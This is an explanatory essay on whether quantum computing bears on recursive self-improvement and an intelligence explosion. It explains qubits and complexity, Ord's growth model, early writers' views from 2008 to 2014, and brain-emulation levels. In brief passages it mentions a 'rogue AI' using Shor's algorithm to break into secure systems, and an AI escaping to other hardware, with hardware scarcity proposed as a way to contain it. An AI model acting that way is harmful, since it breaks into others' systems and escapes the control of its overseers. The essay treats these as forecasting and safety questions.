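# Quantum computing and AI progress: why early writers on recursive self-improvement set it aside, and whether they were right

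## What a quantum computer does, and what recursive self-improvement means

Quantum computing is a way of calculating by controlling the quantum behaviour of physical systems, such as trapped atoms or small superconducting circuits. For some problems it needs far fewer steps than any known method on a classical computer, meaning any computer that works on ordinary bits, including the chips that run today's AI. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round. Its pace depends partly on computing power, so a radically different kind of computer seems relevant, but the people who wrote about recursive self-improvement around 2009 gave quantum computing little room. Whether they were right depends on what quantum computers do, which is narrower and stranger than most popular accounts suggest.

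### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1962) had already imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

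The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively trace it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001 and say that people use it inconsistently. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it more broadly for any loop in which one AI system helps to build the next, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or die out.

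Ord's broad use of "recursive self-improvement" separates the process from its outcome. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that this loop would quickly carry AI far beyond human ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less. The loop in the broad sense is already running, since Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. This need not lead to an explosion because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, ideas may get harder to find or some scarce input may hold the loop back. In their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% and rising.

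Computing power was part of the argument from the start. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He expected computers to have pulses about a million times faster than the brain's, but suspected that they would also need to do an enormous number of things in parallel. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could reinvest its work in more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms. He thought the outcome depended mainly on the rate of return, much as a nuclear pile sustains its reaction only if each neutron leads on average to at least one more.

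Ord's mathematics shows where a better computer would enter. Let the amount of AI research labour be L = C × A, where C is the compute (computing power) devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which AI systems turn compute into work. That labour raises efficiency at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Substituting for L gives

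dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held fixed, growth turns explosive if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Compute does not appear in that exponent, so in this model a one-time improvement in computers speeds up growth without changing whether it turns explosive. If λ is one half, for example, quadrupling C doubles the pace of improvement at every level of A. To change the exponent, AI systems would have to keep improving the computers too, so that C grew along with A.

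That hardware loop is slow. Chan and colleagues note that new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a software improvement can feed into further research almost at once. Genewein and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise expect physical steps such as chip manufacture to dampen self-improvement. Quantum computers are also hardware, so they face the same delays.

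### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the squared size of its amplitude, so the two squares add up to 1. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) describes a quantum computation in three steps: set the qubits to a known starting state, apply a sequence of operations called gates, and measure.

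A simple example uses one qubit and one kind of gate, the Hadamard gate. It turns a 0 into a state with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. It turns a 1 into a state with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If the qubit starts as 0 and is measured after one application of the gate, each outcome has probability (1/√2)² = 1/2, as in a fair coin toss.

Applying the gate twice before measuring creates four routes from the starting 0 to a final result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in his lecture notes, *Introduction to Quantum Information Science*, that we multiply the amplitudes along each route, then add the products for routes that end in the same place.

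| Route | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2 |

The amplitudes for the two routes to 0 add up to 1, and those for the two routes to 1 cancel, so the measurement gives 0 with certainty, even though applying the same gate only once gives a random result. Physicists call this interference. Coin tosses can't interfere because probabilities are never negative and so never cancel, which is why a second toss is as random as the first.

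*Quantum computation and quantum error correction* (Wildon, 2026) shows that measuring the qubit between the two gates makes the final result an even split again. So an unmeasured qubit is not secretly a 0 or a 1 between the gates. The minus sign also matters, although measuring the qubit directly doesn't reveal it. A qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2 and a qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2 both give 0 half the time. But *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) shows that one more Hadamard gate turns the first into a certain 0 and the second into a certain 1.

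Machines with more qubits follow the same rules with longer lists of amplitudes. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), each with its own amplitude, and n qubits have 2^n. Describing fifty qubits takes about 10^15 amplitudes, and describing three hundred takes about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But measuring n qubits yields only one of those readings, which is n bits, and the other amplitudes are lost.

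This is why it is misleading to say that a quantum computer "tries every answer at once". Suppose a search has one right answer among 2^20 candidates, about a million. Twenty Hadamard gates, one per qubit, give every candidate the same amplitude. Measuring at that point gives a random candidate, which is right about one time in a million. As Aaronson points out in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021), anyone could guess as well without the machine. Twenty ordinary coins whose tosses may depend on one another also take 2^20 probabilities to describe, so the long list is not unique to quantum physics. Amplitudes differ from probabilities because they can cancel. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the gates so that contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right answer reinforce one another, without knowing the right answer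 in advance. Researchers know how to get very large gains this way only for problems with special mathematical structure.

### Speedup, complexity and noise

A quantum speedup means that the number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for the best classical algorithm, so there is no general answer to how many times faster a quantum computer is. A quadratic speedup, such as the one that Grover's search algorithm gives, reduces the number of steps to its square root, so a trillion steps become a million. An exponential speedup saves far more. The standard example is factoring large numbers, for which the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm in 1994. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that a quantum computer could find the factors of a 2,048-bit number in hours, whereas the job would keep a classical supercomputer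 busy for trillions of years. If each quantum step takes a million times as long as a classical one, a quadratic speedup saves no time on a trillion-step job, while an exponential speedup makes up for the slower steps after a modest increase in problem size. Classical algorithms can also improve. Aaronson recalls in his Quanta essay that, more than once, someone has found a classical algorithm about as good as a celebrated quantum one.

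Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the problem's size. BQP (bounded-error quantum polynomial time) is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve, with a small chance of error, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Wildon notes that all reasonable models of quantum computing define the same class, so choosing different hardware does not enlarge it. BQP includes everything that classical computers solve efficiently, as well as factoring. Almost all experts believe that it does not include the NP-complete problems, a large family that includes a version of the travelling salesperson's route-planning problem. Proposed solutions to these problems are easy to check, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.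 The experts' belief is unproven, but decades of failed attempts support it. Wildon adds that even the superiority of quantum over classical computers has been proved only "relative to an oracle", meaning in a setting where the algorithm may consult an imaginary black box. Any such advantage is in the time and memory required, because a classical computer with enough of both can keep track of all 2^n amplitudes and so compute anything that a quantum computer can.

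All of this assumes ideal qubits. Real ones are disturbed by stray influences from nearby electric fields or warm objects, which act like unwanted measurements and destroy the interference. The known remedy is quantum error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many unreliable physical qubits. Each logical qubit requires dozens to thousands of physical ones. Qubit counts in headlines usually refer to physical qubits. Error correction works only if the physical qubits' error rate is already low enough. A machine whose error correction lets it run long computations reliably is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The best-known quantum algorithms, including Shor's, need such a machine to run at useful sizes.

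### What AI computing consists of

Today's AI runs on a very different kind of arithmetic: a deep learning model is "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*. A matrix is a table of numbers. The model's learned weights fill some of these tables, the data passing through it fill others, and the chip repeatedly multiplies them together. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about two billion additions and multiplications on two million input numbers. Making the tables ten times larger in each dimension multiplies the arithmetic by a thousand but the data by only a hundred. Larger tables therefore make it easier to keep a chip calculating instead of waiting for data, which another chapter, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, gives as a large part of the reason AI developers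 favour such models. Google's TPU is basically a matrix-multiplication unit attached to fast memory, and makers of graphics processors have moved in the same direction. To take over this work, a quantum computer would have to compete with classical hardware at the task engineers have optimised that hardware for.

The other ingredient is a large amount of data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. These data are ordinary bits, and a quantum computer would have to load them before it could use them.

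Some people still hope quantum computers will help AI because a quantum gate also multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, and the list can be extremely long. The million entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 table would fit into the amplitudes of twenty qubits, but measuring those qubits returns only twenty bits. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025), the physicist Chad Orzel grants the resemblance but doubts that it helps. He finds it unclear that AI involves the right kind of linear algebra, and adds that existing qubits switch far more slowly than the transistors they would replace.

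### Three meanings of "relevant to AI"

Orzel wrote that essay because people kept asking, "Don't we need quantum computers to make AI work?" If AI did require them, recursive self-improvement could not start until good quantum computers existed, and the early writers would have left out the most important thing.

A weaker claim is that AI does not need quantum computers but would be faster or cheaper with them. Spiropulu and Neven suggest that quantum computing might relieve machine learning's "escalating demand for data and computational power". In Ord's equation, this would mean a larger C, or the same C for less money. Orzel replies that quantum computing does not speed up computation in general, and that most problems lack the structure it needs.

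An AI might instead run entirely on classical chips and send particular jobs to a quantum computer. This use as a tool is the core of what Spiropulu and Neven call "Quantum AI", and their best examples are of this kind: factoring, and simulating molecules precisely enough to produce good training data for chemistry models. It contributes to recursive self-improvement only indirectly, for instance if a simulation found a material for better chips.

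One of these three claims can be true while the others are false. An AI that calls on a quantum computer to factor a 2,048-bit number has a useful tool, but it does not think any faster, and it did not need the tool in order to exist. Much of the apparent disagreement between Orzel and Spiropulu and Neven comes from confusing these claims, since Orzel is mostly denying that AI needs quantum computers and they are mostly describing what an AI could do with one. They do disagree about whether quantum hardware would reduce the computation that machine learning itself requires. Neven has a stake in the answer because he founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, but the argument has to be judged on the algorithms.

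## What writers on recursive self-improvement said about quantum computing, 2008–2014

No one who wrote about recursive self-improvement between 2008 and 2014 seems to have published a complete argument for setting quantum computing aside. Their reasons are scattered across conference questions, forum comments, a few lines in a draft and one section of an essay, partly because recursive self-improvement had little academic standing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), observed that academics had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion, and that people discussed it on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

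### Quantum computing around 2009

Quantum computers were still laboratory demonstrations, and none was fault-tolerant. In 2009 physicists at Yale University ran simple algorithms on a superconducting chip with two qubits, and a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a programmable processor from two trapped ions. Both machines were small enough that their results could be worked out by hand. Some laboratories had controlled more qubits than that. In MIRI's February 2014 interview *Ronald de Wolf on Quantum Computing*, de Wolf, a computer scientist at the Dutch research institute CWI, recalled that physicists had built machines with "a handful of qubits" a decade earlier, but he still put the state of the art at "a few qubits".

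The Canadian company D-Wave, which was working with Google by 2009, offered machines with far more qubits. De Wolf thought D-Wave had prioritized the number of qubits over their quality, and that its machines seemed too noisy to have useful quantum computing power.

Quantum computing theory was well ahead of the hardware. When Shor published his factoring algorithm, many physicists expected noise to almost immediately reduce any real quantum computer to a classical one. The theory of error correction partly addressed this objection, but de Wolf thought only building a large machine would settle the question.

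Theorists also had a small stock of methods for designing quantum algorithms, such as detecting periodic patterns (the core of Shor's algorithm) and searching faster. According to de Wolf, much of the field's work was combining these methods and applying them to new problems, and people found a new method only "once in a while". For many other problems, theorists had proved that a quantum computer gives no speedup.

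### The 2009 Singularity Summit

Michael Nielsen gave a talk on quantum computing at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, on 3 October 2009. He was a physicist who had co-written the field's standard textbook. A blogger who was sceptical of the event covered it live for The New Atlantis (2009), and the account mostly paraphrases the speakers.

Nielsen warned the audience against the popular picture of a quantum computer as a machine that is in many states at once. He then described the few known uses. The main example was factoring large numbers, which would break some encryption systems. His remarks on how quantum computing related to the Singularity were speculative. One idea was that a first wave of conventional AIs might build a second wave of quantum ones. In that scenario, AI beyond human understanding already exists before quantum computing contributes anything.

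Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had made the Singularity famous, spoke first in the question period. He said he didn't think quantum computing was necessary for AI that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. He put off answering someone's earlier question about whether consciousness requires quantum computing, then asked Nielsen whether quantum computers could be scaled up. Nielsen replied that progress was slow but would not stay linear, because people would find new methods, as they had with the first computers.

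Kurzweil's remark is the clearest statement on the subject from a prominent figure that year, but the report gives no reasons for it. The remark covers only whether AI needs quantum computers, not whether they would make AI cheaper.

The blogger had recently suggested that much of the hope for the Singularity depended on whether quantum computing could get around the theoretical limits of conventional computers, rather than their limits in speed or memory. He wondered whether it might avoid "having to express intelligence as a computable function". Quantum computers cannot avoid this, because they save only time and memory.

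Some people at technology companies also supported the idea that AI might need quantum physics. The abstract for Google Tech Talks' *Quantum Computing Day 1* (2007) suggested that quantum phenomena "may also prove key to achieving genuine synthetic intelligence", and that explaining higher brain function requires quantum mechanics. Writers on recursive self-improvement were therefore rejecting a view that others held publicly.

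### What the surveys asked

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports interviews with 21 experts, conducted for a survey at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities. One question was whether "quantum computing or hypercomputing" would be necessary for AGI. Hypercomputing means computing things that no ordinary computer could compute in any amount of time, so the question combined a technology that physicists were already building with one that may be physically impossible.

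Their summary gives no answer to this question. It reports that no specific technical approach had strong support from more than a few respondents, and that most preferred to combine several. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later account by a group that studies AI forecasts, lists the quantum question but gives no result. The abstract of the journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), covers dates, funding and the preference for combined approaches. Specialists thought the question worth asking in 2009, but that is not evidence for either answer.

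A larger poll asked experts which research approaches might contribute to human-level AI, but did not list quantum computing as an option. PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, published answers from 170 of the 549 experts approached. About 37% chose "faster computing hardware". Respondents who had quantum computing in mind could have chosen that option or one of the two for other methods, so the poll is better evidence of the pollsters' views on quantum computing than of the experts' views.

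### Loosemore and Goertzel's reply to the quantum objection

The fullest argument from these years comes from *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an essay by two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (a co-author of the AGI-09 survey). The essay replies to a list of possible bottlenecks from the futurist Anders Sandberg. He had asked an email list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence could amplify itself, and had suggested seven candidates, including economic growth, available hardware and the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel added quantum computing, which Sandberg had not mentioned, because the objection came up "from time to time" in popular and scientific writing.

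An ordinary computer can simulate some quantum systems only with a dramatic slowdown, whereas a quantum computer could simulate them efficiently. The objection is that if the brain were such a system, and intelligence depended on its quantum behavior, ordinary computers might be hopelessly slow at thinking.

Loosemore and Goertzel replied in three steps:

- They saw no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. Everything is quantum mechanical at bottom, but a quantum computer also needs coherence, the undisturbed state in which amplitudes can interfere. No one had observed coherence in any system as large and wet as a brain.
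- Even if the brain did use quantum computing, AI might not have to, because there are often many ways to solve the same problem.
- Even if AI did have to use it, this would "merely delay the intelligence explosion a little" while engineers developed the hardware. They called this "the killer counterargument".

The first two steps are reasons to think that AI does not need quantum computers. The third is that even if AI does need them, the explosion would still happen, delayed "a little." This third step is weaker than presented, because it comes with no estimate of the delay. Laboratories had only a few qubits, so "a little" could easily have meant several decades.

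Their own discussion of hardware makes the problem worse. Elsewhere in the essay they considered a first human-level AI that needed a world-class supercomputer. They thought a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. The AI could not then copy itself quickly, and they regarded copying as one of the most important mechanisms of an intelligence explosion. An AI that ran only on quantum computers would face an even more severe shortage. They held that scarce hardware would only dampen the early stages. That may be true, but a quantum requirement could still greatly change when the explosion happened and how fast it went.

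The essay also suggests why Loosemore and Goertzel didn't look to quantum computing for extra speed. Signals in the brain pass between neurons roughly once every millisecond. They thought a machine with a similar design but ordinary electronics could run at least a thousand times faster, and that this alone would be an explosion "worthy of the name". If conventional chips could provide that speedup, an intelligence explosion would not need exotic hardware to begin. Loosemore and Goertzel republished the essay in 2012 as *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, in the academic volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

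### Chalmers on machines that need not be classical

Chalmers, who had spoken at the 2009 Summit, addressed in his paper the physicist Roger Penrose's related objection that human thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thought Penrose was wrong, but pointed out that the case for an intelligence explosion holds even if Penrose was right, because it doesn't require an AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain is a physical system that uses special quantum processes, people could in principle build an artificial system that uses them too.

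This resembles the third step in Loosemore and Goertzel's reply, but Chalmers could defend it more easily. He argued that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which he defined as within centuries. A delay of thirty or forty years to develop quantum hardware would be consistent with that claim, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to forecast AI or prepare for it.

Chalmers also believed that the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI was software, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. On that view, a faster computer, quantum or classical, would not have helped much in 2010. His list of obstacles that might prevent an intelligence explosion included diminishing returns, disasters, shortages of resources and a lack of motivation, but not a lack of quantum computers.

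### Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote another chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". An early draft had two sentences on quantum computing. They wrote that people had overcome early worries about its feasibility, but that it was hard to predict whether it would contribute much to "digital intelligence" because progress depended heavily on "unpredictable insights in quantum algorithms".

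They were too optimistic about the feasibility of quantum computing. Three years later, de Wolf still regarded the worries about noise as only partly answered. They were agnostic about its effect on AI and did not claim that it wouldn't matter.

One reader of the draft, after going through a list of quantum algorithms, wanted it to go further and say that no known quantum algorithm would directly speed up an AI. In the reader's view, Shor's algorithm would help a rogue AI break into secure systems but would not help it think. Grover's algorithm offered a good speedup for search, but classical computers already search lists very efficiently, and the reader found it hard to imagine a quantum computer with enough qubits to search a useful list. The only exception the reader found was simulating quantum systems.

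This comment is the most direct statement from the period about whether quantum computers would make AI faster. It is consistent with what was written by Muehlhauser and Salamon, who were worried about algorithms that might still be discovered, while the reader was describing known ones. The comment did not mention a 2009 algorithm for solving linear equations that later became a major source of hope for quantum machine learning.

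In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser invited comments on a later version, and a reader asked about a footnote that seemed to connect quantum hardware with safety. The reader guessed that an AI on a weak classical computer could move to better classical machines, while one that ran on quantum hardware might have no other machine to move to. The reader also worried that the AI would understand quantum hardware better than people did, and asked whether a weak classical computer would be safer. Loosemore and Goertzel had treated hardware scarcity as a temporary brake on an intelligence explosion, but the reader's guess made it a possible way to contain one.

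### The LessWrong discussions

Much of the remaining evidence comes from LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Its members wrote short comments and rarely supported them with calculations, but they addressed the question more directly than most published authors did.

In *Is research on quantum computing likely to accelerate AGI timelines?*, a discussion from July 2013, a researcher who worked on building quantum computers said the question was difficult. The researcher was tempted to give even odds to AGI arriving before any large quantum computer, meaning one with more than 40 entangled qubits, and to quantum computers speeding up the arrival of AGI only marginally. The researcher expected great benefits for chemistry and physics but could not connect them to the work of building an AGI. The researcher also cautioned that people may have been just as pessimistic about digital computers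 shortly before they became widespread.

In another thread, *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, the original poster had heard the idea only from interested amateurs and wanted to know whether any academics believed it. Most of the replies rejected it. The best case the poster could think of was that the computation needed for quantum chemistry models grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so a classical computer might not manage if the only way to make an AI were to copy a brain in chemical detail. But the poster expected an approximation to be good enough. Another member pointed to the *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* for an overview of the academic debate about quantum effects in the brain.

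The philosopher David Pearce dissented in the same thread, arguing that classical computers will never have unified conscious minds. His objection concerns consciousness, but recursive self-improvement requires only that a machine be good at AI research. Chalmers had made the same distinction by measuring intelligence entirely by a system's behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious.

A LessWrong discussion in 2014 produced the clearest forecasts of which technology would come first. One participant expected quantum computers to give at most a quadratic speedup on most tasks that matter to machine learning. They predicted that classical computers would remain better for a long time before quantum computers overtook them, after which progress might be somewhat faster. With a full quadratic speedup, doubling the number of steps lets a quantum computer search four times as many possibilities,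 whereas a classical computer can search only twice as many. The participant thought that other influences on the rate of progress would probably outweigh this effect, and that quantum computing mattered mainly as one more reason to expect cheap computation in the distant future.

A second participant, who had run algorithms on a D-Wave machine, was more pessimistic about hardware. They were fairly certain that no one would build a fully entangled 512-qubit computer within twenty years, and bet that it would take more than fifty. They expected human-level AI by 2064. They therefore concluded that quantum computing would probably have no effect on the first self-improving AI, though it could have a "huge effect" on AI afterwards.

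### Where quantum computing did not come up

Muehlhauser interviewed de Wolf for MIRI in the same year. He asked how quantum computing researchers choose their projects when no one can yet build the machines they study, and explained that MIRI's own research was even more speculative. Asked about the chance of an uncontroversial 500-qubit quantum computer within twenty years, de Wolf put it at more than two thirds. Muehlhauser also asked whether the world should replace vulnerable encryption within about that time. De Wolf said it would be wise to start at once for sensitive data, because intelligence agencies were probably already storing encrypted messages to read later.

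Muehlhauser did not ask de Wolf whether quantum computers would speed up AI, though de Wolf would have been a good person to ask because learning theory was one of his interests. The omission fits the view that the subject was unimportant, but it can't count as an argument for it, because Muehlhauser may have just wanted advice on doing speculative research.

The same caution applies to two of Yudkowsky's exchanges. In 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake the rest of the world. None of the first fifteen chapter titles in the collected debate mentions quantum computing, but titles are weak evidence of what they discussed. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson described their recorded conversation as "mostly about the Singularity and the Many-Worlds Interpretation". The Many-Worlds Interpretation is a theory about what quantum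 mechanics means, and people can discuss it at length without considering what a quantum computer would do for an AI.

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, instead see a tradition of connecting quantum computers with superintelligence, beginning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. They also cite a 2013 essay in which Goertzel expected the Singularity to involve a variety of technologies, including quantum computing. Two years earlier, he had argued that a need for quantum computing was no obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible, because a technology can play a part in an event that would have happened without it. These examples show that not all early writers ignored quantum computing, but Grabowska and Gunia themselves conclude that quantum technologies offer no clear path to superintelligence.

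### The argument in four premises

No single author set out the whole case, but the scattered remarks fit together into one argument:

1. Human-level AI does not require a quantum computer.
2. Quantum algorithms speed up few of the tasks that AI consists of.
3. Useful quantum computers are decades away.
4. AI will therefore come first, and any gains from quantum computing will follow it.

The writers concluded that people who study recursive self-improvement can give quantum computing a low priority. Their support for each premise was uneven, and some of it was only opinion.

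| Premise | Who gave reasons for it | Who stated or assumed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not require a quantum computer | Loosemore and Goertzel | Kurzweil, as reported in The New Atlantis; most of those who replied in the LessWrong thread on whether AI needs quantum computing |
| Quantum algorithms speed up few AI tasks | The reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's early draft | The quantum computing researcher on LessWrong in 2013 |
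| Useful machines are decades away | The D-Wave user on LessWrong in 2014, who cited persistent problems with noise | Nielsen, in part: he called progress slow but gave no date |
| AI will come first | The D-Wave user, by comparing expected dates | The 2013 researcher, as one of two possibilities; Nielsen, in his scenario of a second wave |

The claim that AI would come first is the weakest of the four. Even if quantum computers were far off, AI might have been further off still, as several forecasts from the time suggested. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent at AGI-09 gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. De Wolf's impression was that experimental physicists increasingly expected a large quantum computer within one or two decades. Anyone who believed all three should have expected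 the quantum computer to arrive first. De Wolf's 500-qubit machine might not have been useful, since it might have yielded only a handful of logical qubits, but the forecasts still gave no clear reason to expect AI first.

The conclusion that quantum computing deserved a low priority can hold without that claim, because either a small speedup or a late arrival is enough to justify it. If quantum computers had arrived in 2025 and human-level AI in 2050, but quantum algorithms sped up few of the tasks that AI consists of, those 25 years of quantum computing would have done little to bring AI closer. If quantum computers could speed up all of machine learning, but AI arrived decades before them, they would have played no part in the start of an intelligence explosion. The researcher who split the odds on LessWrong in 2013 was dividing them between these two possibilities.

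These writers gave quantum computing a low priority but still thought it could be useful. The reader who saw no direct speedup for AI expected quantum computers to break codes and simulate quantum systems. The 2013 researcher thought they would greatly accelerate parts of chemistry and physics, and the D-Wave user allowed for a huge effect on AI in the long run. They were all judging what would matter for the first self-improving AI. Few people worked on the subject at the time, so they had to choose what to think about.

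Both arguments for the conclusion assume that AI does not require a quantum computer. If it does, human-level AI could not arrive before the quantum hardware it needs, so quantum computing would be one of the first things an AI forecaster should study, even if that hardware were a long way off.

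## Whether intelligence requires quantum computation

The early writers' first premise was that human-level AI does not require a quantum computer. People who reject it usually hold one of three views. Penrose thinks that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce. A more modest view is that the brain runs algorithms but uses quantum effects to run them quickly, so a classical computer would be far too slow to match it. Others, including Pearce and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, think that consciousness depends on quantum effects. This last view is about experience rather than ability, so a machine's achievements can't refute it.

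### The limits of algorithms

Some well-defined problems have no algorithm. Turing's example was deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a program H always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist, and only a hypercomputer could solve the problem.

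A quantum computer is not a hypercomputer, because a classical computer with enough time and memory can simulate it. If a quantum program could solve the halting problem, a classical simulation of it could too, and Turing proved that no classical computer can solve that problem, even with unlimited time and memory.

Some people have hoped for more because an amplitude can take any value in a continuous range, so a single qubit seems to hold infinitely many digits. Grabowska and Gunia reply that no one could read those digits. Measuring a qubit yields at most one bit, and a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. They are right that quantum computers offer no hypercomputation, but this is weaker evidence against a quantum route to superintelligence than they suggest. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to design machines better than people do, which doesn't require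 solving Turing's problem. A quantum computer that made such a machine practical would matter even if it could compute nothing that a classical computer couldn't. Grabowska and Gunia consider that possibility separately and find no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects.

Penrose's argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true although the rules can't prove it, so human understanding can't consist of following rules. The usual objection is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent. If human reasoning followed some enormous set of rules, people would not know what the rules were, let alone whether they were consistent.

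Even if Penrose is right, today's kind of quantum computer would not help, because a classical computer can simulate it. His theory needs new physics. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, describes the theory he developed with Hameroff, in which proteins inside neurons enter a superposition, a state with amplitudes for two or more possibilities. According to the theory, the superposition collapses on its own when it reaches a threshold set by gravity, and this collapse supplies the step that no algorithm can reproduce. The quantum computers that engineers are building do not use this process.

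### How much detail a copy of the brain would need

The idea that the brain is a fast quantum computer is easier to test. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, gives the most detailed treatment from the period. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a software model that behaves as the original would. This is a stricter test than the premise requires, because an AI doesn't have to copy a brain. If classical computers could run even a faithful copy, human-level AI would not need quantum computers.

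The answer depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system has a level below which the details stop mattering. You can imitate a computer, for example, by copying what happens to its bits and ignoring the exact currents in its circuits. The brain may also have such a level. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven candidate levels, adapted from a workshop participant's scheme, and estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at most of them.

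| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical and ion states within neurons | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
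| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

The level 5 estimate of 10^22 operations a second, for example, comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and assuming that each is updated 10,000 times a second, with a thousand operations per update.

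In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. None of the answers Sandberg and Bostrom report went as far as level 11. The participants, who included Hanson and Ord, were a small group with a special interest in emulation, so their votes are weak evidence about the brain.

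Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "very unlikely" that brain emulation would require quantum computation. They knew of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary quantum chemistry, and neuroscientists already had plenty of classical mechanisms by which neurons might compute. If they were wrong, they wrote, the consequences would be "profound", because the scanning methods proposed so far would fail and the emulation would have to run on a quantum computer.

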